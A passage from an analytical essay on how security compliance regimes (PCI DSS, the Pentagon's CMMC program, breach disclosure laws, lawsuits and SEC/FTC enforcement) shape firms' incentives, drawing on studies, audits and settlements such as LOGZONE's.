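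A certificate also covers only some of a firm's systems. Because every control costs money, a Verizon director advised firms to separate the systems that handle cards from the rest of the network and secure the card systems. This is sensible, but the certificate then doesn't show whether the rest is secure. Assessors also check only a sample of the covered sites and devices. The retailer Target counted as compliant in 2013, when thieves took the details of 40 million cards because of what Rahaman and colleagues call insecure practices in its internal networks.

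Vendors also compete for customers. In 2007 Jeremiah Grossman, whose company WhiteHat Security was on the Council's list of scanning vendors, told Vaas that some customers disputed the severity of flaws because they needed to pass. His company sent them to a vendor it thought would pass them more easily. Rich Mogull, a security consultant, described merchants telling vendors, "if you're too tough we'll go to somebody who will pass us." Grossman had a commercial reason to disparage cheaper rivals, but his account of his own company's referrals is harder to dismiss. Mogull also objected that vendors could sell the remedies for the problems they found. The Council's general manager, Bob Russo, replied that merchants could buy those remedies elsewhere.

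Rahaman and colleagues make the same argument about incentives, and it fits well with their finding that scanning vendors waived mandatory repairs. The experiment can't show motive, since a vendor may have honestly judged an exposed database to be a small risk. The Council told Rahaman's team that it warns vendors or removes them from the list after customers complain, but a merchant that got an easy pass has no reason to complain. Someone other than the merchant could choose and pay the vendor, an arrangement that researchers have tested with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

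In March 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine assessment firms, including Verizon, to explain how they worked (FTC, 2016). Its questions included how the firms bid for business and what percentage of clients they found compliant, according to Data Protection Report (2016). The answers could have shown how often assessors fail the clients who pay them, but the agency does not seem to have published a study.

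### Whether the rule raised the floor

Defenders of PCI DSS can accept all of this and still argue that card data would be less safe without it. Mogull, who criticized the scheme, agreed that it was improving security. He told Vaas that big retailers had begun encrypting the data in their payment terminals for the first time. The FTC has also used the standard as a minimum. Its settlement with the hotel company Wyndham required compliance with PCI DSS and annual independent audits, according to Francis.

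Evidence that the standard reduces breaches is weaker. In 2014 a Verizon director told eWeek that most companies breached in the previous five years were not compliant at the time. But only 11.1% of the firms Verizon assessed in 2013 were fully compliant at the interim stage. If that rate held for all firms, about 89% of breached firms would be non-compliant even if the standard had no effect. A fair test would compare the compliance of breached firms with that of similar firms that were not breached. Verizon would be well placed to run one. Slides by its associate director Loïc Breat, in *Beyond PCI*, show that it has a large business in investigating breaches as well as in assessing compliance.

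The evidence that PCI DSS reduces card fraud is also weak. Park and Hastings write that studies have shown a reduction, but they cite a master's thesis and a book chapter. They also argue that compliance is higher under laws with harsher penalties, and they give success rates of 32% for PCI DSS and 92% for the US health privacy law. They calculated the 92% from how rarely the regulator fined anyone, so a law whose regulator never issued a fine would score 100%.

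The best evidence for the rule's defenders is the number of controls firms have in place. eWeek reported that the share of firms with at least 80% of the controls rose from 32% in 2012 to 82% in 2013. The average share of controls missing has stayed below 8% since 2015. These firms probably have more safeguards than they would have chosen without the rule, though no comparison group exists to confirm it. Verizon's data cover only firms that undergo full assessments, not the many small shops that fill in a questionnaire and buy a scan.

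## Defence contractors: self-assessment, independent checks and fraud penalties

Companies that work for the US military also have to follow a fixed list of security controls. For years the Department of Defense took their word that they did, much as banks rely on small merchants' questionnaires. The main difference is that a merchant that misstates its security risks a penalty mainly after a breach, while a defense contractor can owe three times the government's loss even if it is never attacked. The Pentagon planned to require outside assessments starting in November 2026 but suspended the plan about four months before then.

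### The contract clause and the first audits

The rules protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government restricts but does not classify, such as technical data about military equipment. Since October 2016, a standard clause in defense contracts has required companies that keep CUI on their own networks to follow a NIST publication, SP 800-171. Its 110 requirements include two-factor login, regular checks for vulnerabilities, reviews of network activity and protection for data on portable drives. The clause set a deadline of December 31, 2017, but according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), a contractor could comply either by implementing a requirement or by having a plan to implement it.

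The DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, had already checked some contractors at the request of the Secretary of Defense. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), it selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out because their contract had expired or involved no controlled unclassified information (CUI), or because the CUI was kept on government systems. The auditors found deficiencies at all nine that remained, including missing two-factor login, weak passwords, unfixed known vulnerabilities, and unprotected CUI on portable drives.

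The auditors did not draw the nine at random, so the share of such contractors with deficiencies is uncertain. The same result from a random sample would imply with 95% confidence that the share was at least 72%. The deficiencies also varied in seriousness. One contractor's remedy was to cut the time before an idle account locked from 60 minutes to 30.

The audit's findings about the Pentagon itself matter more. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before or after awarding a contract. They did not always know which contracts involved CUI and did not consistently mark documents that contained it. A contractor could therefore hold sensitive files without knowing they were sensitive, and protect them badly without anyone at the Pentagon noticing. The chance of getting caught, *q* in the first section's model, was close to zero.

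The inspector general published five such audits between 2018 and 2023, covering 29 contractors, and each time found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance. In October 2023, 24 of the auditors' 116 recommendations were still open, some after four years.

### How a score can be negative

In November 2020 a new rule required contractors to score themselves against the 110 requirements and post the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not implemented. It loses five points if the gap could let an attacker do serious damage to the network or steal the data, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect. For a company that lacks *a* five-point, *b* three-point and *c* one-point controls:

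score = 110 − 5*a* − 3*b* − *c*

There are 44 five-point controls, 14 three-point controls and 51 one-point controls. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, without which a company can't calculate a score. The possible deductions add up to 313, so a company with only a plan scores 110 − 313 = −203. Two controls, two-factor login and encryption, allow partial credit.

The score is easy to misread because it looks like a percentage. A company that fails 20 five-point requirements scores 10, although it meets 90 of the 110. The weighting improves on Verizon's all-or-nothing count of fully compliant merchants, but contractors still scored themselves, and usually nobody else looked at the evidence.

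### The certification program

Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to build something stronger, and in 2020 the department established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, companies objected to the complexity of the first version and to the cost of outside assessments. The Pentagon announced a simpler version in November 2021 and completed the rule in October 2024. CMMC's main purpose was to check whether companies met existing security requirements, and it added few new ones for most of them.

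| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and required a self-assessment to win the contracts it covered. The second, due a year later, would have required an outside assessment for many contracts involving CUI. The Pentagon planned to cover all relevant contracts by November 2028.

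A contractor hires and pays its outside assessor, as merchants do under PCI DSS, which gives the assessor the same reason to be lenient. For some protection, the Pentagon has government assessors inspect each assessment firm's own network and requires firms to be authorized by an accreditation body, The Cyber AB. Nobody seems to have tested these assessors as Rahaman and colleagues tested scanning vendors, so it isn't clear how strict the assessors are.

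### LOGZONE's perfect score

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, won a Navy contract in March 2021 to manage property for the Navy's oceanographic command at a site in Mississippi. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with the company, LOGZONE reported a perfect score of 110 on October 13, 2021. It won a second Navy contract in November 2022. On February 2, 2024, the Pentagon's own assessors completed a review and gave the company a score of −170.

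LOGZONE had therefore lost 280 of the 313 points that a company can lose. Each control fully in place is worth at least one point, so the company had at most 33 of the 109 scored controls fully in place. The assessors did what the Pentagon calls a medium assessment, reviewing documents and talking with the company rather than testing its systems. A closer inspection might have changed the score, but would have been very unlikely to recover 280 points.

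The government alleged that LOGZONE billed the Navy from May 2021 to March 2025 while knowing it had not met the security requirements. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144, of which $253,572 was restitution. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* states that the claims were only allegations and that liability had not been determined. The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether someone at LOGZONE lied or filled in a form without understanding it.

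The Navy also kept paying LOGZONE after a bad result from an independent assessment. LOGZONE's last invoice under the agreement is dated March 8, 2025, 13 months after government assessors scored the company near the bottom of the scale. The officials who approved the invoices may never have seen the score.

### Liability without a breach

The government relied on the False Claims Act, a law from the Civil War. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim (up to $27,018 in 2023). "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a manager who signs a score without checking it can be liable. The law therefore covers some companies that wrongly believe their own claims, a group that the model in the first section leaves out.

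In a cybersecurity case, the false claim is usually an ordinary invoice. By billing the Navy, a contractor implies that it has met the important conditions of the contract, including the security controls. The government doesn't have to show that anyone broke in. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million over security flaws in equipment it sold to federal agencies, and the government contended that its claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. The LOGZONE agreement doesn't mention data theft either.

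The government must show that the falsehood mattered to its decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government paid in full while knowing about the violation, that is strong evidence that the falsehood didn't matter. LOGZONE could have used the Navy's 13 months of payments to make this argument in court, and that may have helped it get a lower settlement. LOGZONE paid double damages, but Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) points out that companies that settle generally pay less than triple damages anyway.

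The law also rewards insiders by letting private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, typically 15 to 30 percent according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). An employee who maintains the network knows which controls are missing, while an outside assessor might visit only once in three years. The defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025, of which a whistleblower received $851,000. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 the same year after members of the university's own cybersecurity team sued. The government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score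 of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist.

Some cases did not involve insiders. The LOGZONE case came from the government's own assessment, so nobody received a reward. A very small company may also have no employee who understands the requirements well enough to notice that its score is wrong.

The Justice Department has pursued these cases more actively since it launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021. In fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, it reached nine cybersecurity settlements worth over $52 million. Cases in 2025 and 2026 also involved large manufacturers, including Raytheon and Honeywell Aerospace. The pace has been uneven, and the first publicly reported cybersecurity settlement of fiscal year 2026, LOGZONE's, came in the ninth month.

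### What a false score costs, and what compliance costs

The Pentagon and the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, have published very different cost estimates. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the Pentagon's figure, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) gives the SBA's.

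| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Outside assessment of a small company that already has the controls (Pentagon) | about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor |
| Compliance for a small company that assesses itself (SBA) | up to about $388,600 |
| Compliance for a small company that needs an outside assessment (SBA) | up to about $593,800 |
| Navy payments to LOGZONE under both contracts | $682,193 |
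| LOGZONE's settlement | $507,144 |
| Average cybersecurity settlement, fiscal year 2025 | about $5.8 million |

The Pentagon's figure is lower mainly because it leaves out the cost of implementing the controls. Contractors have had to implement them since 2017, so the department counted only the cost of proving compliance.

If LOGZONE's settlement is the penalty *F* and the SBA's lower estimate is the cost *c*, then for a company that ignores its own losses from an attack, compliance is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above 77%. At the SBA's higher estimate, the controls cost more than the penalty, so compliance would not be cheaper even if detection were certain. Even the lower estimate is 57% of what the Navy paid LOGZONE over four years. An honest company with only these two contracts would probably not have bid for them, so when nobody checks compliance, small contracts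 can go to bidders who misstate their security.

These figures make cheating look somewhat safer than it is. The SBA's estimates show how high costs can go rather than what a typical company pays. Settlement amounts exclude lawyers' fees, and the LOGZONE agreement reserves the government's right to bar the company from future contracts. A company that depends on defense work would fear being barred more than the payment.

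The average settlement was more than ten times as large as LOGZONE's, but large settlements mostly come from large organizations, whose controls also cost more. Settlements are also rare. If a quarter of the 12,075 contractors in the inspector general's 2019 list misreport their security, nine settlements a year would cover 0.3% of them, or about 2% over the six years the government usually has to sue. With a 2% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $19 million to justify spending $388,600. The quarter is a guess. Some of the nine settlements did not involve defense contractors, which lowers the real chance, while government assessments and whistleblower reports that lead to no public settlement would raise it.

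### Higher scores and less confidence in them

CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defense contractors, surveys them regularly. In its surveys, the mean self-score rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026, while the share of contractors with high confidence in their own scores fell from 94% in 2024 to 65% in 2026. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, noted that the scores had reached a record high as contractors were doubting them.

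CyberSheath has a commercial interest in contractors worrying about their scores, so its finding that confidence fell calls for more caution than its finding that scores rose, which makes its customers look better prepared. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) compares CyberSheath's results with a survey by Kiteworks, another vendor. The rise in confidence in the article's title seems to contradict CyberSheath's finding, but they could both be true if contractors feel more confident about the program in general and less confident that their own scores would hold up in an assessment.

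A mean of −25 implies that the average company lacked at least 27 controls, and a mean of +51 implies at least 12. This is a large improvement if companies scored themselves honestly, but the average company in 2026 would still have fallen short of the 88 points needed for a conditional Level 2 certificate, which gives a company 180 days to close its remaining gaps.

The prospect of outside assessments could explain both trends. Contractors expected to face an assessor from November 2026, so many bought the missing controls, and their scores rose. As they prepared, they also learned how much evidence an assessor would ask for, and some realized they could not prove what they had reported. Before then, a company could easily be 94% sure of its evidence because it had never had to show it.

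Scores may also have risen because contractors inflated them. Since November 2025, contractors have needed a self-assessment to win the contracts covered by the first phase, which gave them a reason to do so. Employees who knew about the inflation would then report less confidence. Weak companies may have left the defense market and dropped out of the survey, which would raise the average without any company improving. If the threat of checks had mainly made contractors more honest, many scores would probably have fallen, as MORSECORP's did when it finally corrected its score.

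I expect the threat of checks explains much of the fall in confidence, and real spending explains some of the rise in scores, but the surveys can't separate real improvement from inflation. The Pentagon could do so by comparing the scores companies gave themselves with the scores its own assessors gave them. The suspension also provides a rough test, because if the approaching assessments caused the doubts, confidence should recover in the next survey even if security has not improved.

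### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase and ordered a 60-day review of the whole program. Contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments from active solicitations. According to the Pentagon chief information officer's *About CMMC* page, contracts may require only self-assessments during the pause. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and affirm each year that they do, and the government can still do its own assessments.

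The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave cost as a reason, especially for small companies, which make up about three-quarters of the defense industry. In the announcement, Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, spoke of "prohibitive compliance costs." DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) quotes Callye Keen, the chief executive of a small manufacturer that Davies visited that week, on the choice he faces each year: "Do I hire another engineer? Or do I meet CMMC compliance."

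Small companies also have to pay for compliance before they can recover the cost. CSIS explains that a company on a fixed-price contract has to recover it through the price of later bids. A company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it earns anything, which gives existing contractors an advantage. Large contractors made this worse by demanding Level 2 from subcontractors whose work did not involve CUI, in case it might later. Those subcontractors paid for controls that protected no sensitive government data, which is a form of means–ends decoupling.

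The department's other main reason was a shortage of assessors. In December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors for an industry of about 200,000 companies. Most of those companies would not have needed an outside assessment, and GAO gives no figure for how many would. If 20,000 did, each assessment firm would have had to complete about 72 assessments a year to assess every company once every three years. GAO had warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials told GAO that they could waive the requirement where necessary, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program.

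### The critics' answer

Opponents of the pause argued that the department had attributed the cost of the controls to the assessment. CSIS makes this point, and the SBA's figures support it. The SBA's two estimates differ by about $205,000, roughly a third of the higher one. A company would still spend the other $388,600 under self-assessment, which the Pentagon has kept. The pause therefore saves a company more than a third only if the company also skips some of the controls. If an assessment costs $102,000, as the Pentagon estimates, a company that implements all the controls would save even less.

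Supporters of the pause can answer that $205,000 is a lot for a company with 20 employees, and that assessors might demand expensive proof of controls that already work. Subsidies would have been another option. According to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, a proposal in the annual defense bill would have created a $50 million grant program for assessments. At $102,000 each, that would cover about 490 small companies' assessments, so Congress would have had to spend far more to solve the problem.

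The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that nothing could replace outside verification and that self-assessment had already failed. It would lose its role without the assessors, but the inspector general's audits support its view. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, also argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, opposed weakening the requirements, according to the compliance vendor Secureframe. The association's position is more persuasive because its members would bear the cost of compliance.

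Davies told contractors who had paid for assessments before the pause that "every dollar spent on security is a wise dollar spent," DefenseScoop reported. That is fair for money spent on controls, but less so for a certificate that no contract could now require. The White House had withdrawn its software attestation rule only six months earlier. In both cases, suppliers who waited spent less than those who prepared early, and companies may remember this the next time an agency announces a deadline.

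### The reform task force

A task force of officials from several Pentagon offices, the SBA and the White House first met on July 16. It asked industry for comments by August 14, and Davies promised to publish its report. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the department had received more than 1,100 replies totaling over 10,000 pages. Over half of them supported the pause, according to *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026). This is weak evidence of what contractors as a whole think, because five of the task force's seven questions were about cost and administrative burden, which gave companies with complaints more reason to reply.

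Davies said the program should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. The payment card figures support this, since many merchants let controls lapse within months of an annual assessment, and a CMMC certificate would have lasted three years. Davies also acknowledged complaints that the Pentagon marks CUI inconsistently, a problem its inspector general reported in 2019. Better marking would reduce costs for companies that hold little CUI without weakening protection for the rest.

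The task force also asked whether the Pentagon could accept commercial security products as evidence of compliance. A small company that kept all its CUI with a secure cloud provider would have fewer controls to run and demonstrate. But the provider cannot tell whether the company's staff share passwords or copy files to a home computer, so someone would still have to check.

In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). During the pause, a contractor with an inflated score has to worry mainly about government assessors and employees who know the real score.

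## Cyber liability: breach disclosure, lawsuits and product law

Unlike defense contractors, most American companies face legal trouble over security only after a break-in. They then have to tell the people whose data they lost and may have to compensate them. Makers of flawed software could also be held liable for selling a defective product, but American courts have rarely done this and European law is only now starting to. In the first section's model, each of these three duties should raise *s*, the share of the harm that the firm bears.

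### Disclosure laws and identity theft

California enacted the first American breach disclosure law in September 2002. It required companies that discovered unauthorized access to Californians' personal data to notify those people promptly. Other states copied it, and by 2018 all 50 had such a law. Legislators hoped that people who received a notice would cancel cards or freeze their credit files, and that companies would protect data better to avoid the embarrassment of sending one.

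States adopted the laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could use states without a law as a comparison group in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011). Using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from all 50 states for 2002 to 2009, and controlling for income, unemployment, population and other reported fraud, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. A preprint by Romanosky and colleagues had estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

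The result is fragile. In the preprint, the reduction appeared a year after adoption but not at 18 months, and stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. The complaints cover identity theft from every cause, and companies' data breaches account for at most 35% of the cases with a known cause. If the laws affected only those cases, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean at least 17% fewer breach-related cases. That is a large drop to expect from breach notices, which 44% of identity theft victims ignored, according to a survey the preprint cites.

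Kesari (2024) separated breach disclosure laws by what they require. Identity theft reports fell by about 10% where companies also had to notify a state regulator. This is plausible, because a regulator can investigate a company, while a customer who gets a letter can do little except leave. Reports rose by 4% where the law made no exception for low-risk breaches, perhaps because people who receive more notices also complain more.

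### Did companies improve their security?

Studies disagree about whether state breach notification laws reduce the number of breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed the laws, and no decrease in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term. Kim, Wang and Wu, in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found a significant reduction in breaches. They also found that firms subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with computing expertise and to repair weak controls. Both teams compared states that adopted the laws at different times.

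Neither can count breaches that nobody reports. A new law forces companies to reveal breaches they would once have hidden, so the reported count may rise even as security improves, and Vaaler and Greenwood's null result could hide a real gain. Reported breaches could also fall without any gain in security, since a company that stops looking for intruders finds fewer breaches to disclose.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, avoided the problem by measuring a security practice directly. Web servers usually transmit their software version, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, had saved this information. Using records for 213,810 companies, he compared firms based in California with firms elsewhere, before and after the California law. The Californian firms ran software that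 was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. By one of his estimates, the gain was about ten days, on software that was on average more than a year and a half old. He may have underestimated the effect, because many firms outside California had Californian customers and so also had to obey the law.

Budgets and job titles seem to have changed more. Ashraf and Sunder, in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that firms became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment and have a cybersecurity officer after the disclosure laws. But appointing an officer is easier than maintaining a patching routine, and the study is better evidence of firms' intentions than of their security practices.

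The theory behind the laws also assumes that customers punish careless companies. In September 2014 the retailer Home Depot disclosed that criminals had stolen 56 million payment card numbers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used one large bank's records of debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores for the 20 weeks around the announcement. They compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, a rival chain, within three miles with 114 that did not, because they reasoned that angry customers could switch most easily where a Lowe's was nearby. Sales at the two groups did not diverge.

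The sales estimate has a standard error of nine percentage points, so the data are compatible with a drop of up to about 18%. The estimate for customer visits is much more precise and makes a drop of more than 5% unlikely. The method would also miss any loss that all the stores shared. Still, it is hard to find a company that lost many customers for long. Romanosky and colleagues cite an event study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day of disclosure and soon recovered. If customers and investors barely react, disclosure adds little to *s*.

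### Why victims rarely recover their losses

To sue over a data breach in US federal court, a person has to show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough on its own to support a claim for damages. Most people whose data has leaked face only that risk when they sue. Those who suffer identity theft have to connect it to one breach, even though criminals may have obtained the same Social Security number from several companies.

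Marriott fought a class action over its 2018 breach, which affected more than 130 million people, by arguing that the plaintiffs could not demonstrate economic harm (Pang and Vance, 2025). *Breached and Denied*, the paper that describes this defense, examines refused mortgage applications as a possible hidden harm of breaches. Even if a researcher finds such harm across thousands of borrowers, an individual borrower can seldom prove that the breach caused the refusal.

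Courts in many states also refuse to award purely financial losses in negligence cases, reasoning that contracts should allocate them. A typical software license leaves those losses with the customer by providing the program "as is" and capping damages at roughly the fees paid. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million or more. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often do not cover. Few customers can afford a lawsuit like Delta's, and the airline's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike.

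Contracts can also help victims recover money. Home Depot agreed to pay about $160 million to card companies and banks, whose claims were based on contracts and card network rules. It agreed to pay consumers $19.5 million, including the cost of identity protection services, or about 35 cents for each stolen card number. Together the payments equaled about 0.2% of one year's revenue.

A legislature can fix damages in advance so that victims don't have to prove their losses. Since 2020, Californians have been able to claim $100 to $750 each if a company's failure to maintain reasonable security led to the theft of certain unencrypted data. For a breach affecting a million Californians, damages would total at least $100 million. That could exceed the harm the breach caused, in which case *s* in the model would be greater than one.

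### Legal shields for firms that follow a standard

Some states offer protection from lawsuits as a reward for good security. Ohio passed the first of these safe-harbor laws in 2018. A company with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's, can use that as a defense against claims that its poor security caused a breach. Utah and Iowa have similar laws. Connecticut's law protects only against punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

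Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether companies in these states adopted more controls. The effect may well be small, because a defense against lawsuits is worth little if the lawsuits usually fail anyway, and it offers no protection from regulators or card companies. Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum. That objection is weaker in Ohio, where a company has to prove its conformity in court against lawyers who are paid to find gaps. Such a test would be stricter than most assessments that merchants and contractors buy for themselves, though it happens only after a breach.

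The closest thing to evidence comes from an exception in many disclosure laws that spares companies from notifying anyone if the lost data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff reports that Miller and Tucker (2011) found more encryption at hospitals in states with this exception. But Miller and Tucker found no sign that encryption reduced publicized data losses, and losses through dishonest insiders and missing computers increased. The exception therefore seems to have led hospitals to adopt encryption without an apparent reduction in publicized losses, an example of means–ends decoupling. A safe harbor promotes the practices listed in its text, so its value depends on how well those practices work.

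### How lawsuits keep findings off paper

Fear of lawsuits also affects what a company learns from a breach. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, except for confidential communications with lawyers (attorney–client privilege) and material prepared for litigation (work-product immunity). Companies therefore often put a lawyer in charge as soon as they discover an intrusion, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators.

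*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 to examine how this affects investigations. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, according to a companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). They included employees of 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two cyber insurers. The researchers coded 23 lawyers' answers to 24 questions and sent the participants a summary to correct.

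None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to list "all the screw ups." One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a report in fewer than 5% of claims. When lawyers did allow a report, they usually edited it, and many wanted recommendations left out. If a company received nine written recommendations and carried out three, a plaintiff could use the other six against it after the next breach.

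Several lawyers blamed a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One for the decline in written breach reports. According to Greenwald, in *Cyber Breach Response*, the bank already had a contract with an investigation firm, and after the breach its outside lawyers hired the same firm for essentially the same services. The firm's report went to 50 employees, four regulators and an auditor, and the court ordered the bank to hand it over to the plaintiffs. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of the lawyer's cases produced written reports before the ruling, and that at least 75% produced none afterward.

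Greenwald counted a dozen disputes of this kind since 2015, and courts ordered disclosure in nine. In the other three, the consultants who advised the lawyers did not share their work with the team repairing the systems. A company that wants to keep a report secret therefore has good reason to withhold it from the employees who could use it. It could commission a second investigation for the repair team, but the interviewed lawyers said this was uncommon.

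The missing reports cause practical problems. Investigators said security staff use written reports to get money from senior managers, who otherwise have to guess the avoided harm *H*. When findings are only discussed aloud, employees who join later can't consult them. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the victim's defenses had been good, so the most instructive breaches were the least likely to be recorded. Insurers and regulators lose the information too, because lawyers fear that sharing a document will end its protection.

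Many of the lawyers disputed that this matters much, arguing that investigators can explain their recommendations orally and that written ones are often boilerplate meant to sell further services. *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, an article by the law firm Shumaker, maintains that "The goal is not to hide adverse facts" and that privilege allows candid legal analysis. That candor is valuable, but it doesn't help engineers who never hear the analysis.

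A better objection is that the interviews document what lawyers do but not what happens to security afterward. Woods and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people avoid blaming their own profession for bad outcomes. Investigators also have a financial interest in written reports, since they are paid to write them. Nobody has compared later breaches at companies that received a written report with those at companies that didn't. Some evidence from Britain supports the link to litigation. Woods told The Stack that breach lawsuits are less important there and that the extreme form of the practice is much less common.

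Schwarcz and colleagues proposed a new privilege that would cover breach investigations whether or not a lawyer ran them. They would also require companies to preserve and disclose specific technical evidence, to keep them accountable. The payment card rules already require a certified investigator to establish the facts after some breaches. Under the proposal, plaintiffs would lose their best document, the investigation report, and get raw evidence instead, which might suit a well-funded law firm better than a small one.

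### Statements to investors and customers

Companies can also face liability for what they claim about their security. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website that described strong access controls and password rules. The SEC alleged that the company's staff knew its security was weaker than the statement described. In an internal presentation in 2018, Brown had written that the "current state of security leaves us in a very vulnerable state."

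The judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, but the fraud claim over the Security Statement survived. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the court treated the company's other public statements before the attack as puffery, found its first announcements of the attack not misleading, and held that the rules on internal accounting controls do not cover cybersecurity.

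That claim would still have been hard to win. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that Brown did not draft the statement, and that SolarWinds published it for customers nearly a year before it sold shares to the public. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never finalized it. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case for good, on the sole condition that the defendants waive claims against the government, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The agency's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), calls the decision an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on other cases.

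American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reported that security professionals had feared the case would discourage them from documenting weaknesses. Their concern resembles the one about breach reports, because the evidence against Brown included his own honest warning. But the SEC's surviving claim was about a public statement, and a company can avoid that kind of claim by publicly describing only the practices it follows. If courts punish the gap between public statements and internal documents, a company can close it by improving its security, but toning down the public statements or writing less internally is cheaper.

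The FTC can act against deceptive claims to consumers and against "unfair" practices, without showing that anyone misled investors. *Why Your Company's Cyber Breach Isn't Currently a Bad Thing* (Kentucky Law Journal, 2016) describes a federal appeals court ruling that unfair practices include inadequate data security. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from accessing its customers' calls, while holding keys that could have given it access. Zoom settled without a fine, but had to set up a security program and undergo an independent assessment every two years.

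The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can if the company later violates the resulting order. Twitter settled with the agency over its security claims in 2011. In 2022 it paid $150 million for targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. In the model, *F* is small for the first false claim and large for the second, so companies that have never dealt with the FTC have little reason to worry.

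### Europe's two product laws

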